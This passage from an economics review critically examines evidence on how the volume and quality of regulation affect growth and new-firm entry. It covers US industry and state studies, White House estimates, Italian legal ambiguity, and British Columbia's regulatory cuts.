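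From their theory, the three economists derived two equations for each industry, one for investment and one for output, with regulation in both. They had only about 35 yearly observations per industry, too few to estimate the coefficients reliably one industry at a time. They therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian method, which treats the coefficients of the 22 industries as draws from a common distribution. Where an industry's own data are thin, its estimates move towards the average of the others, and where the data show a strong, clear pattern, the estimates move less.

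Finally, Coffey and colleagues used their equations to simulate growth through 2012 with each industry's restrictions frozen at their 1980 level. In the simulation, annual growth was 0.8 percentage points higher and the economy was nearly 25 per cent larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000 per person.

The two headline figures do not quite match. For an economy to be 25 per cent larger after 32 years, it must grow about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. Growing 0.8 points a year faster would make it about 28 per cent larger. The gap is small in 2012, but it widens when others project the slower growth over further decades.

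### Testing the 0.8-point estimate

The study is weakest at establishing cause and effect. Coffey and colleagues found no plausible instrumental variable for regulation, so their estimate depends on the timing of rules and output within each industry, and on their theory being right. In Granger tests, regulation helped forecast an average of 2.8 of five economic outcomes, while an average of 2.4 of the five helped forecast regulation. The economy seems to influence regulation almost as strongly as regulation influences the economy.

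This result also casts doubt on Dawson and Seater's finding that influence runs only one way. If a boom attracts regulators in one industry and a slump attracts them in another, the two effects may cancel out in national totals. At the industry level, two-way influence could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether agencies respond mainly to slumps or to booms.

Coffey and colleagues used regulation from earlier years to explain later outcomes, which rules out the effect of a slump on rules made in the same year. This method doesn't account for long slumps. Finance struggled for years after 2008, and the rules that arrived in 2010 and 2011 were followed by several weak years that they did not necessarily cause.

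The output equation has 18 coefficients for each of 22 industries, or 396 in total, fitted to about 770 observations. Pooling the industries limits over-fitting, which is an advantage over Dawson and Seater's method. But pooling works only to the extent that industries respond alike, and there is no strong reason to think that farms, banks and chemical plants do.

The model does not estimate the effect of regulation precisely. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, examined the working paper in 2017 in Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*. He noticed that actual GDP fell below the model's 90 per cent band for the frozen-rules economy only in 2008, 28 years into the simulation and in the middle of a deep recession. He took this as a sign that the model could not describe the recession, not as evidence of regulation's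 effect. The late date alone is not strong evidence against the model, because a slow drag on growth would take many years to stand out from the noise. The coincidence with the financial crisis is more concerning. The upper edge of the band also climbs steeply, so the model cannot exclude losses much larger than 25 per cent.

Chinn further objected that equations multiplying past regulation by other changing variables are sensitive to their assumptions and to the values from which the computer starts its search. He also objected that, in several industries, the equations implied investment would have been lower without the added rules. Coffey and colleagues can fairly count this in their favour, because it shows that their equations did not force regulation to look harmful everywhere.

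Their other main defence is that they took the form of their equations from theory before they saw the results, whereas Dawson and Seater searched many possible forms for the best fit. That removes one way of finding a pattern by accident, but the estimate can be no better than the theory, and Chinn doubted that the evidence for this family of growth theories was strong. The simulation also goes far beyond the data, because federal restrictions have rarely fallen and none of the 22 industries experienced anything close to a 32-year freeze.

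Finally, the headline GDP figures are scaled up from estimates for the 22 industries, which assumes that the rest of the economy would have responded in the same way.

Dawson suggested that this estimate is smaller than his own because it starts in 1977, missing the earlier decades, and because it counts restrictions instead of pages. Both reasons are plausible, but two teams studying the same country with models from the same family of growth theory still disagree by a factor of about two. The studies agree that the effect on measured growth is negative, which is some evidence that it is. But they share a method that would tend to find a negative effect whenever rules accumulated while growth slowed for other reasons, as happened in the United States after 2000.

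### Old states and young states

McLaughlin, who co-wrote the 22-industry study, has since used data on US states to try to establish whether regulation causes slower growth. In a 2024 working paper, he and John Wong used the state version of RegData and found that a 10 per cent increase in restrictions lowers a state's growth by 0.37 percentage points a year. McLaughlin summarises the paper in an explainer for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that brings cases against government regulation.

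McLaughlin and Wong introduce an instrument for regulation, the number of years since a state joined the Union. They took the idea from Mancur Olson, who held that stable societies accumulate interest groups, which obtain more rules. If older states have more rules for this reason, and if age affects growth in no other way, researchers can estimate the effect of rules on growth from the part of regulation that age explains. Reverse causation is not a concern because a slump cannot change when a state joined the Union.

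Olson's theory contradicts the second condition. He blamed unions and cartels as well as regulation. If he was right, a state's age affects its growth through all three, but McLaughlin and Wong attribute the whole effect to regulation. If he was wrong, they have less reason to expect age to predict regulation.

Age is also tied to geography and history. The oldest states lie along the Atlantic coast, and many of the youngest are in the West. Cheap housing, migration, warm winters and the decline of older manufacturing towns could all make young states grow faster than old ones. The result held when McLaughlin and Wong added geographic controls, tried different delays between rules and growth, and measured regulation in several ways. Those checks help with the differences they cover, but they cannot rule out a separate effect from interest groups, which the theory itself links to a state's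 age.

Every state gets one year older each year, so age is useful for comparing old states with young ones but provides almost no evidence about what happens when a single state adds or removes rules. This matters for McLaughlin's claim that a typical state could raise its growth rate by about 1.5 percentage points by eliminating 40 per cent of its regulations. He seems to have multiplied 0.37 by four, which assumes that the effect of a 10 per cent difference between states can be scaled up in a straight line, and that a state which cuts its rules would come to resemble one that never had them. If the effect is instead proportional, so that each further 10 per cent cut has the same effect, the gain would be about 2 points. Either gain would be enormous, since an extra 1.5 points of growth a year for 20 years makes an economy about a third larger.

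The proportional reading implies that a state with twice as many restrictions as another should grow about 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly, which would leave many states with almost no growth. State rulebooks differ by much more than a factor of two, and California's is several times as long as those in the least regulated states. Yet California grew faster than the country as a whole in the 2010s. It has advantages, including the software industry, that could have hidden some harm, but to hide an effect this large they would have had to add several points of growth every year.

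Even a sound estimate for states would not apply to the whole country. When a firm leaves New Jersey for Texas because Texas has fewer rules, New Jersey's growth falls and Texas's rises, but national output may hardly change. States also share the same technology, so rules in one are unlikely to slow invention everywhere. A separate study of state legislation found the opposite, that more detailed laws were associated with faster growth.

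### From estimate to official figure

In 2017 the White House Council of Economic Advisers opened the summary of *The Growth Potential of Deregulation* with the 0.8-point figure. The report described excessive regulation as a tax on the economy. Chinn pointed out that the figure was almost the only number about growth in the report, and that it came from a working paper not yet published. He also noted that the advisers had left out a well-known 2007 study by Jalilian and colleagues, who linked growth to the quality of regulation, which may matter as much as its quantity.

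The second chapter of the 2026 *Economic Report of the President*, *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*, uses the figure again. The president's economists put the loss at $5.4 trillion in 2024 dollars and add that it is "likely much larger" because the data end in 2012. They give no range of uncertainty and don't mention the problems with showing that regulation caused the loss. Whether the loss is larger depends on whether the drag continued after 2012, which nobody has estimated with the same model. The chapter also cites a 2014 estimate of $13,000 in compliance costs per employee. That estimate came from a report for a manufacturers' lobby, and according to The Regulatory Review, the Congressional Research Service used it to illustrate the weaknesses of top-down studies.

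The chapter contains a second growth estimate, which uses no data on growth. The White House puts the lifetime cost of the rules issued under President Biden at $5.02 trillion, after adjusting for costs that it thinks agencies leave out, and equates repealing them with 0.78 points of extra growth a year for 20 years. This is close to the first estimate of 0.8 by coincidence and does not confirm it. With the agencies' own total of $1.8 trillion, the gain is 0.29 points.

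Both numbers match the result of dividing the lifetime cost by a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, and finding the yearly growth that would add that percentage over 20 years. A cost of $1.8 trillion is 6 per cent of GDP, which works out to 0.29 per cent a year. But firms pay a lifetime cost once, spread over the life of the rules, whereas an economy that is 6 per cent larger produces an extra $1.8 trillion every year. An additional 0.29 points of growth for 20 years would add more than $18 trillion of output altogether, about ten times the cost it is meant to represent. If this is how the White House reached its figures, it treated a one-time cost as a lasting change in output. Its forecast that deregulation would cut federal deficits by $1.1 trillion to $2.9 trillion over ten years multiplies the same growth figures by a budget rule of thumb, so it would have the same fault.

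According to a footnote, the calculation treats every dollar of cost as pure waste and assumes that the rules bring no market benefits, an assumption "surely violated in practice". The White House argues that this is offset by the productivity gains estimated in Coffey and colleagues' study, which the calculation leaves out, but that estimate is also uncertain.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, extends the estimate to 2035 in *Budgetary and Economic Effects of Federal Regulatory Growth since 1980* (2025). It starts from the 25 per cent loss in 2012 and assumes the 0.8-point drag continues. By 2035 the lost output would equal half of actual output. The institute estimates the total loss from 2026 to 2035 at $166.9 trillion, or $460,000 per person.

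The institute also ran a version in which the drag weakens over time, because firms adapt to old rules and later rules have less growth left to slow. It considers this consistent with Coffey and colleagues' own results. The total is still $135.7 trillion, since most of it comes from output that the model counts as already lost by 2012. But a fading drag would mean that much of the harm is closer to a level effect, and that repealing old rules would bring back less growth than one would expect from the headline number.

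The White House chapter goes on to defend the president's January 2025 order on AI, which told agencies to suspend measures that hinder AI innovation. The growth studies are little help in judging that decision. Coffey and colleagues' data stop in 2012 and Dawson's in 2016, before any government had written rules for general-purpose AI models. Dawson and Seater also found that the different parts of the federal rulebook tended to grow together, which makes it nearly impossible to separate their effects in a national series. In their 2005 draft, few of the Code's 50 subject headings helped to forecast the economy when tested alone, although all of them together did. The resulting estimate is an average over rules on subjects such as bank capital, pesticide labels and aircraft seats, and no one can use it to work out what a requirement to test AI models would cost.

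## Studies comparing industries: new firms and jobs

If regulation keeps new firms out, entry should fall most in the industries where federal rules grow fastest. The economists James Bailey and Diana Thomas tested this and found that regulation reduces the number of new firms, while Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, using almost the same data, found no effect.

### The fall in US startup rates

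The US startup rate, which includes new branches of existing companies, fell from 13.7 per cent in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession. New firms alone declined more steeply, from about 15 per cent of all firms in 1980 to 10 per cent in 2011, according to Goldschlag and Tabarrok in *Is Entrepreneurship in Decline?*. New jobs also became a smaller share of employment, and the share of firms at least 16 years old rose from less than a quarter in 1992 to 34 per cent in 2011.

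The decline worries economists because new businesses often bring better methods. Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite a study of US retailing in the 1990s, in which nearly all the growth in output per worker came from more productive shops displacing less productive ones.

### How the comparison works

Both pairs of economists used fixed effects, in versions of the same equation:

entry = industry effect + year effect + b × log of restrictions + error

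Suppose that over ten years the rules on chemical makers grow by 40 per cent and the rules on furniture makers by 10 per cent. The startup rate falls from 9 to 7.5 per cent in chemicals and from 12 to 11 per cent in furniture. The industry effects adjust for furniture always having a higher startup rate, and the year effects adjust for the decline that the two industries share. After these adjustments, the startup rate fell half a percentage point more in chemicals, where rules grew faster. The estimate of b summarises such differences across all industries and years, and a negative b means that startup rates fell more where rules grew more.

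This reading is correct only if nothing else happened to chemical makers that changed both their rules and their startups.

### Fewer new firms

In *Regulating Away Competition* (2017), Bailey and Thomas used RegData's restriction counts for 215 narrow industries, such as animal food manufacturing, from 1998 to 2011. They found that a 10 per cent increase in an industry's restrictions went with 0.5 per cent fewer new firms and 0.9 per cent less hiring. The effect on new firms was almost as large a year later. Their census figures record new workplaces rather than new companies, so a new branch of a supermarket chain counts as a new firm.

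In the 2015 working paper that preceded the article, Bailey and Thomas concluded that regulation affects small firms more than large ones, but their figures do not show this. With 10 per cent more restrictions, births fell by 0.4 per cent among firms with fewer than five employees and by 0.6 per cent among firms with 500 or more. Hiring fell by 0.5 per cent in the small firms and 0.9 per cent in the large ones. The large-firm estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the small-firm estimates. The abstract of the 2017 article no longer claims that regulation affects hiring more in small firms, and reports that it holds back employment growth in all firms.

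The evidence that regulation protects established companies is somewhat better. Closures did not rise as rules increased, and among large firms they fell by about 0.9 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in restrictions. That fits the theory that big companies welcome rules that keep competitors out, although the result only just passed a lenient statistical test.

Bailey and Thomas also counted how many agencies regulate each industry and found no effect on firm births, closures or hiring. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that rules do the most harm when several agencies regulate the same firm, since two agencies may each impose only one light duty.

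The effects are small. Federal restrictions grew by 24 per cent over the period, and this growth is estimated to have reduced the number of new establishments in the average industry by about 30 a year, out of roughly 2,500.

### No effect on startup rates

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used a later version of RegData and 75 broader industries from 1999 to 2013, and measured entry by the startup rate instead of the number of births. Their estimate of b was 0.661, with a standard error of 1.043. Taken literally, 10 per cent more restrictions would raise an industry's startup rate by 0.06 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 0.2 points either way. The effects on job creation and job destruction were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They had expected to find that regulation played a large part in the decline in American entrepreneurship.

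They then looked for harm that the main test could have missed:

- Rules may take time to bite, so they added restrictions from one and two years earlier, and found no significant effect.
- Small firms may suffer while large ones don't, so they split job creation and destruction by firm size. The only significant result was that large firms created more jobs as rules increased.
- Rules on one industry may raise costs in another, so they used data on what industries buy from each other to measure how heavily each one's suppliers and customers were regulated. Startups did not fall as this indirect regulation grew.

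Startups rose significantly with rules on suppliers. By this estimate, a 10 per cent increase in suppliers' restrictions adds about 0.7 percentage points to the startup rate, which averages 10.6 per cent. Regulating an industry's suppliers is unlikely to attract that many new firms. More likely, the industries whose suppliers faced new rules were growing for some other reason that the study's design failed to account for. The same kind of error could affect the main estimates, including Bailey and Thomas's.

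The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*, objected that Goldschlag and Tabarrok had relied too heavily on RegData, which does not measure what each rule costs. Goldschlag and Tabarrok had tested for random error in the counts by comparing industries over longer periods, up to 14 years. Real changes in rules add up over time while random errors do not, so any hidden harm should have become clearer, but it did not. This test does not address the institute's objection, because a cheap rule and a costly one have equal weight regardless of the period.

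Two economists who commented on the article had a deeper worry about cause and effect. Beata Javorcik suggested that regulators may be turning to fast-growing industries that they had previously left alone. Andreas Madestam pointed out that new technology can both create a need for rules and replace workers. Goldschlag and Tabarrok separated rules written for a particular industry from general rules, such as those on employers' record-keeping, because regulators' attention and industry lobbying should mostly affect the first type. Neither type was associated with fewer startups. This partly answers Javorcik's objection but not Madestam's, since a new technology could affect both types.

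### Counting births or measuring a rate

Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, reran both studies on matching data and concluded that the results conflict because the studies measured the entry of new firms differently. Bailey and Thomas used the logarithm of the number of births, so in their equation a given percentage increase in rules lowers births by the same percentage in every industry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the startup rate, so in their equation the same increase lowers that rate by the same number of percentage points in every industry.

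Chambers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two industries with startup rates of 4 and 10 per cent. If new rules take two points off each rate, the rates fall to 2 and 8 per cent, so the first industry loses half its startups and the second loses a fifth. If the rules instead deter a fifth of would-be founders in both industries, the rates fall to 3.2 and 8 per cent. The proportional version is more plausible, because a new compliance cost probably deters a similar share of founders in different industries.

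Yet this cannot fully explain why Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no effect. If rules reduced births by the same percentage everywhere, they would also lower the average startup rate, and a large enough sample would show it. Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies that b in the startup-rate equation should be about −0.53, which is half the size of Goldschlag and Tabarrok's standard error, so they had little chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would have required about 30 times as much independent data.

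Each measure can also be misleading. An industry that loses customers to imports will have fewer births whatever regulators do, and if its rules increase at the same time, Bailey and Thomas's method would attribute the fall to the rules. Startup rates are less vulnerable to this, because the number of existing establishments shrinks too. But startup rates can recover while the harm continues. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, of which 10 per cent close each year and 100 new ones replace them. A new rule cuts births to 90 a year, and the startup rate drops to 9 per cent. The industry then shrinks towards 900 firms, at which point the startup rate is back to 10 per cent, although ten fewer firms open each year than before the rule.

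Chambers and colleagues also estimated both equations with three versions of RegData, for both broadly and narrowly defined industries. The table converts their results into the effect of 10 per cent more restrictions. Asterisks mark estimates that are significantly different from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| RegData version | Industries | New establishments | New hires | Startup rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
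| 2.0 | Broad | −0.9% | −2.0% | +0.01 points |
| 2.0 | Narrow | −0.3% | −0.6%* | −0.01 points |
| 2.1 | Broad | −4.0%* | −5.9%* | +0.06 points |
| 2.2 | Broad | +0.5% | 0.0% | +0.01 points |
| 2.2 | Narrow | −1.3% | −1.0%* | −0.01 points |

They conclude that Bailey and Thomas's results hold up whichever version is used. That conclusion seems too generous for new establishments, where the estimates range from a slight gain to a 4 per cent loss and only one is significant. Using the same version and level of detail as Bailey and Thomas now gives an insignificant 0.3 per cent. The hiring results are more consistent.

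### The alternative model

Chambers and colleagues then proposed a model in which the effect of rules depends on how many startups an industry already has:

startup rate = industry effect + year effect + c × last year's startup rate + b × (log of restrictions × last year's startup rate) + error

Here a negative b means that extra rules lower the startup rate by more percentage points in industries with many new firms. Their estimates of b were all negative, between −0.04 and −0.21. In an industry with a startup rate of 10 per cent, 10 per cent more restrictions would lower the next year's rate by between 0.04 and 0.2 points. From these estimates, they attributed most of the measured decline in dynamism to regulation.

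They were right to let the effect vary with the startup rate, but putting the logarithm of that rate into Goldschlag and Tabarrok's equation would have been simpler. The equation they used instead introduces a new problem. Startup rates tend to return to normal after an unusually good year. If they return faster in heavily regulated industries, b will be negative even if the rules deter nobody.

The equation also has no separate term for regulation, so regulation can have an effect only through last year's startup rate. When the three economists later added that term, the results were mixed. More regulation was associated with less job creation in industries that had been creating many jobs, but with more in industries that had been creating few. For startups, the pattern depended on which version of RegData they used.

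The estimates are also suspiciously precise. Each startup estimate is between 33 and 80 times its standard error, yet the simpler equation could not establish the direction of the effect in the same data. The statistical method can greatly understate uncertainty when there are few industries. The results table also leaves out version 2.2, the newest the researchers had. The extra flexibility makes sense in principle, but these estimates are too fragile to show that regulation caused most of the decline.

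### How much of the decline could regulation explain?

Goldschlag and Tabarrok report that restrictions on the average industry rose by 3.3 per cent a year, or 58 per cent over 14 years. Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies that an increase of that size would cut firm births by 2.3 per cent. If the number of existing establishments stayed the same, this would lower the average startup rate of 10.6 per cent by about 0.24 percentage points. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's estimate implies that the rate would instead be 0.3 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The 0.24-point fall is well inside that interval, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

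From 1980 to 2007 the startup rate fell by two points, or about one point every 14 years. A loss of 0.24 points would be roughly a quarter of that. Bailey and Thomas's own figure for the growth of rules, 24 per cent over their period, implies a loss of about 0.13 points, or an eighth of the decline. Their figure may be the better guide to the total, because the 3.3 per cent is a simple average across industries and a few very large jumps pull it up. Even the 0.24-point loss is only a tenth of the steeper fall in new firms, about 2.3 points every 14 years.

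Goldschlag and Tabarrok's estimate is too imprecise to show that regulation had no effect. Their interval extends to a loss of 0.6 points, which would be more than half of a typical 14-year decline. At the panel discussion of their article, the economist Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln asked for confidence intervals so that readers could see how large a harm was consistent with the data.

Their best argument that regulation is not the main cause is that dynamism has fallen in lightly and heavily regulated industries alike, in most states, and in other rich countries. This argument does not depend on RegData. Slower labour force growth could cause such a general decline, because fewer new workers means less need for new employers. An economy-wide regulatory burden could also cause it, but that burden would have to have grown in many countries at once.

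### When high profits stop attracting new firms

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon asked whether new firms still enter the industries where profits are highest, rather than whether startups declined. They measured expected profit with Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's stock market value to the book value of its assets. As Philippon explains in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, a high q should attract new firms because investors expect large profits relative to the cost of entering.

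From the 1960s to the late 1990s, the number of firms grew faster in industries with a high q. After that, the link between q and entry fell to about zero. In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Gutiérrez and Philippon consider two main explanations, either that entry had become more expensive or that large firms had gained a greater advantage from their size. They reject the second and conclude that lobbying and regulation made entry harder. In their data, growing regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

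This is another way to reconcile the two earlier studies. If rules hold back small firms but protect large ones, the effects could largely cancel out in an industry's average. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards similarly found in 2022 that regulatory growth led to fewer small businesses but did little harm to large ones. Goldschlag and Tabarrok also found that large firms created more jobs as rules increased, which fits this explanation, but they found no significant loss among small firms.

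One weakness of the evidence on lobbying is that companies don't lobby at random. An industry with a few rich firms can afford more lobbyists, and it may attract few new firms for reasons other than lobbying, such as valuable patents. Tobin's q has also become harder to interpret. Book values leave out most of what firms spend on developing software and brands, so q can rise because these assets have become more important, without any increase in the profit a newcomer could expect. That could weaken the link between q and entry even if entering an industry had become no harder.

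### What industry comparisons miss

The year effects hide any harm that falls equally on every industry. If minimum wages, tax rules and health insurance requirements deterred one founder in ten in every industry, the estimate of b would still be zero. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's test of general rules has the same problem because it relies on some industries being more exposed than others.

Comparisons between industries, like those between states, can exaggerate the harm. If new rules for clinics lead ten founders to open gyms instead, the gap between the two industries widens by 20 startups, even though the country's total number of startups is unchanged.

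Federal restriction counts also leave out law made by state courts. Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite research showing that workers changed jobs less often in states whose courts had made it harder to dismiss employees.

An average across industries can also hide large effects of particular rules. Goldschlag and Tabarrok estimated a separate effect for each of the 50 subject headings in the Code of Federal Regulations. The estimates clustered around zero, some positive and some negative. Bailey (2021) later surveyed the research in *An Introduction to the Effect of Regulation on Employment and Wages* and concluded that regulation can create or destroy jobs and push wages up or down, depending on how it is written and where it applies.

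The census data used in both of the main studies record a firm's size but not its age, so neither Bailey and Thomas nor Goldschlag and Tabarrok could test whether regulation had reduced the number of young firms that grow very fast. These firms are the most likely to be bringing a new product or method to market. Since 2000 the United States has had fewer of them, as well as fewer young firms overall.

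## Natural experiments: US state laws, British Columbia and the French 50-employee rule

Comparisons between industries leave cause and effect uncertain, so economists have also looked for natural experiments. Candidates include the statutes that US states copy from one another, British Columbia's decision to cut its rules by a third, and the French labour duties that begin when a firm reaches 50 employees.

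### Laws that US states copy from each other

Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, studied the statutes that the 50 US states enacted from 1965 to 2012. Statutes are laws passed by a legislature, unlike the agency rules in RegData. They used a program to analyse the grammar of each sentence and count provisions, such as a duty, a ban or a grant of power to an official. They then compared the number of provisions a state enacted in each two-year period with the growth of its output per person.

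Because a growing state may pass more laws to govern its new industries, they used an instrument based on what other states were doing. A program sorted the statutes into 18 topics, such as health care, taxes and education, and each state received a value for each period:

instrument = sum over topics of (topic's share of the state's laws in 1955–64 × average growth of law on that topic in the other 49 states)

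Suppose the other states pass 20 per cent more health law and the same amount of road law as before. State A had devoted 10 per cent of its earlier legislation to health and the rest to roads, so its value is 2 per cent. State B had split its earlier legislation equally between the two, so its value is 10 per cent.

Economists have long used this kind of instrument to study jobs. A town full of car workers gains most when car making booms nationally. Ash and colleagues found the reverse for laws. States like A went on to legislate more than states like B. They explain that copying a statute takes less work than drafting one, and a state with little health law has more to copy.

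The instrument is largely unaffected by a state's current growth. A boom in Ohio cannot change what Ohio legislated on in the 1950s, and it has little influence on how much health law the other 49 states pass. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) showed in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* that such instruments can be valid even if the starting shares are not random, provided there are many national shocks and they are as good as random. This instrument uses only 18 topics, although each provides a new shock every two years. The result held with anything from 6 to 48 topics, and no single topic accounted for it. Laws passed in the following two years did not help explain current growth, as they might have if growing states had already been about to pass more laws.

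The copying explanation is less secure. It depends on how much law a state already has on a topic, but the instrument uses the topic's share of the state's laws. A state with many laws could have plenty of health law that still makes up a small share. When Ash and colleagues used amounts instead of shares, the instrument barely predicted how much a state legislated. A state that wrote little health law in the 1950s may also have been poorer, and poor states were catching up with rich ones for part of this period. Ash and colleagues controlled for each state's initial income, letting its effect differ in every period, and the estimate fell only slightly.

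They found that a 10 per cent increase in copied legislation raised growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, compared with average growth of 3.1 per cent. Because they measured growth over two-year periods, the gain is about 0.05 to 0.1 points a year. The main estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is barely statistically significant, and some estimates with more controls are not significant. Wages and profits rose, but the numbers of jobs and workplaces did not. They did not measure innovation.

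### Rigid clauses and "if" clauses

The average combines two types of provision with sharply different results. A rule that every power plant must fit a filter is rigid, while a rule that a plant must fit one if its emissions exceed a limit is contingent. Ash and colleagues classed a provision as contingent if its sentence contained a term such as "if", "unless" or "provided that". The test is crude, since their list also included "where" and "should". It classed about a fifth of all provisions as contingent.

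Increasing contingent provisions by 10 per cent raised growth by about 0.6 percentage points per two-year period, while the same increase in rigid provisions lowered it by nearly as much. The contingent share fell from 19.3 per cent in the 1970s to 18.6 per cent in the 2000s. In a footnote, Ash and colleagues accept that changes in legislation over the whole period may therefore have reduced output. Their main result estimates the effect of a small increase in copied law and does not show that half a century of accumulated statutes made the states richer.

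They explain the benefit of contingent clauses with the economics of contracts. Once a supplier has built special equipment for one customer, that customer can demand a lower price. A detailed contract protects the supplier and so encourages the investment. Similarly, a firm may hesitate to build a plant to suit one state's laws if it cannot tell how regulators and courts will apply them. A law that sets out what happens in each situation reduces that risk.

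The theory implies that extra law should help most where firms rely on custom-made inputs, where little law exists and where the future is hard to predict. The estimates fit all three predictions:

- Growth rose in industries that buy custom-made inputs, such as electronics, but not in those that buy standard commodities, such as metal processing.
- The effect was strongest in states that had passed the least legislation over the previous ten years.
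- The effect was about twice the average when local newspapers mentioned economic uncertainty most often, and close to zero otherwise.

These tests split an already imprecise estimate into smaller pieces, and the margins of error for the two groups of industries overlap. The results by subject are also a reason for caution. Tax and spending laws had the largest effect, economic regulation had a smaller one, and laws on social matters and government procedure had none, so part of the gain from "more laws" may come from tax breaks and subsidies.

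### Why other studies of state rules found harm

McLaughlin and Wong found that states with more restrictions grow more slowly. Their result and Ash and colleagues' can both be right, because McLaughlin and Wong counted rules written by agencies and Ash and colleagues counted statutes. The instrument Ash and colleagues used for statutes had no effect on the volume of agency rules or court decisions, and their result was the same after controlling for both.

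The studies also measured different quantities. Ash and colleagues counted the flow of new provisions, whereas McLaughlin and Wong counted the stock of restrictions in force. Suppose a state has 200,000 provisions in force and enacts 10,000 every two years. A 10 per cent increase in the flow adds 1,000 provisions, or 0.5 per cent of the stock, while a 10 per cent increase in the stock adds 20,000. An extra 1,000 useful provisions could help even if 20,000 average ones would do harm. If the extra law comes in only one period, growth rises in that period and then returns to normal, which economists call a level effect.

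The copied laws are unlikely to be typical, either, because earlier research found that policies tend to spread between states when they succeed. Drunk-driving laws, for example, spread only if they had reduced deaths. As with RegData, counting legal text can also make deregulation look like regulation. In 2005 Texas passed a law deregulating parts of its local telephone market, which added many detailed provisions to the count.

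The three economists say on the economics site VoxEU that their result is probably specific to US states, which can learn from one another and have relatively capable agencies. They warn that in countries with weaker institutions, more detailed law may add complexity without the benefits.

### Badly drafted laws in Italy

Italy provides evidence for that warning. In *From Weber to Kafka*, Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) argue that when a bureaucracy works badly, voters cannot easily tell whether a law has succeeded, so incompetent politicians can pass laws just to look like reformers. The extra laws then slow the bureaucracy further. Italy produced many more poor-quality laws after political instability surged in the early 1990s.

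*The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2026) measures legal uncertainty by how often Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation, the highest court for ordinary cases, disagreed with the lower courts. Disagreement was more common in cases that involved poorly drafted laws, and some lower courts were less predictable than others. A reform that merged courts moved some firms to a different court through no choice of their own. Firms that faced more legal uncertainty invested less and grew more slowly.

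From this, the four economists calculated that Italy's GDP would be about 5 per cent higher if its laws were as clear as its constitution, or almost €110 billion a year according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italy loses almost 110 billion euro a year through poorly written laws*. Reverse causation is unlikely because firms did not choose which court they moved to when the courts merged. But a new court can also be faster or slower than the old one, so the estimate depends on separating the clarity of the law from the efficiency of the court. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that rewriting every law would work like moving a firm to a more predictable court.

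In a 2025 version of their paper, Giommoni and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the loss, about 3.3 per cent of GDP, arose over the previous 20 years. That is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The loss grew as laws accumulated, but their wording caused it, so a country could presumably recover some of it by redrafting laws without repealing any.

### British Columbia's two-for-one rule

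In 2001 British Columbia began cutting its accumulated regulation, as many critics of such regulation recommend. Its economy had grown by 2.6 per cent a year since 1994, compared with 3.9 per cent for Canada as a whole. Jones (2018) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Testimony on the Benefits of a Deregulatory Agenda*, that business owners blamed high taxes as well as excessive regulation. Some of the rules were hard to defend, such as those setting the size of nails in forest bridges, the size of television sets in bars and the number of par-4 holes on golf courses. Glen Clark, premier in the late 1990s, later explained that his activist government had run out of money, and regulating cost it nothing.

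The party that won British Columbia's 2001 election had promised to cut the regulatory burden by a third in three years. Officials counted 330,812 requirements in statutes, regulations, guidance and forms, and ministries had to remove two for each one they added. The policy was only seven pages long, according to the Mercatus Center's *Cutting Red Tape in Canada*, and ministers had to confirm that each new rule was necessary and cost-effective. After three years the number of requirements had fallen by 37 per cent. In the five years after the reform began, the province's economy grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than Canada's.

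Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, tried to measure how much of this turnaround the cuts caused. They first compared the change in growth in British Columbia with that in the other nine provinces, using 135 industries from 1997 to 2015. Output per person in British Columbia's industries grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the reform and 1.4 per cent afterwards. In the other provinces, growth fell from 4.3 to 0.7 per cent, so British Columbia gained 4.4 percentage points relative to them.

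More than four-fifths of that gain comes from the slowdown elsewhere. The method assumes that British Columbia would have slowed by the same 3.6 points without the reform. Its output per person would then have shrunk by 3 per cent a year for well over a decade, which is not believable.

Coffey and McLaughlin had doubts about this comparison too, so for each industry they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other provinces that had followed British Columbia's path before 2001. The estimated gain fell to 1.4 points a year, of which 0.8 still came from a slowdown in the comparison group. This version is better, but the data begin in 1997, and a mix of provinces can match three or four years of figures by chance. The Asian financial crisis also hurt British Columbia in those years, because the province sold much of its timber to Japan, so some recovery was likely whatever the new government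 did.

The government also cut personal income tax by 25 per cent in 2001, abolished the sales tax on production machinery and scrapped a tax on corporate capital. Later in the decade, world prices for coal and copper rose steeply, and Vancouver prepared to host the 2010 Winter Olympics. Coffey and McLaughlin's strictest version controls for anything that affected an industry equally across Canada in a given year, which would include much of the effect of copper prices on copper mines. It does not control for the extra work that a mining boom brings to nearby builders and lawyers, or for provincial taxes.

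To separate the effect of rules from that of taxes, the two economists tested whether output grew more in the industries whose rules fell more. A tax change that affected all industries equally would not influence the result. But the machinery tax mattered most to industries that use a lot of machinery, and those may have been the ones with the most rules to cut. Only British Columbia and Ontario had usable counts, and British Columbia's were missing from 1998 to 2002, so the most important change, from before the reform to after it, is a single average over six years.

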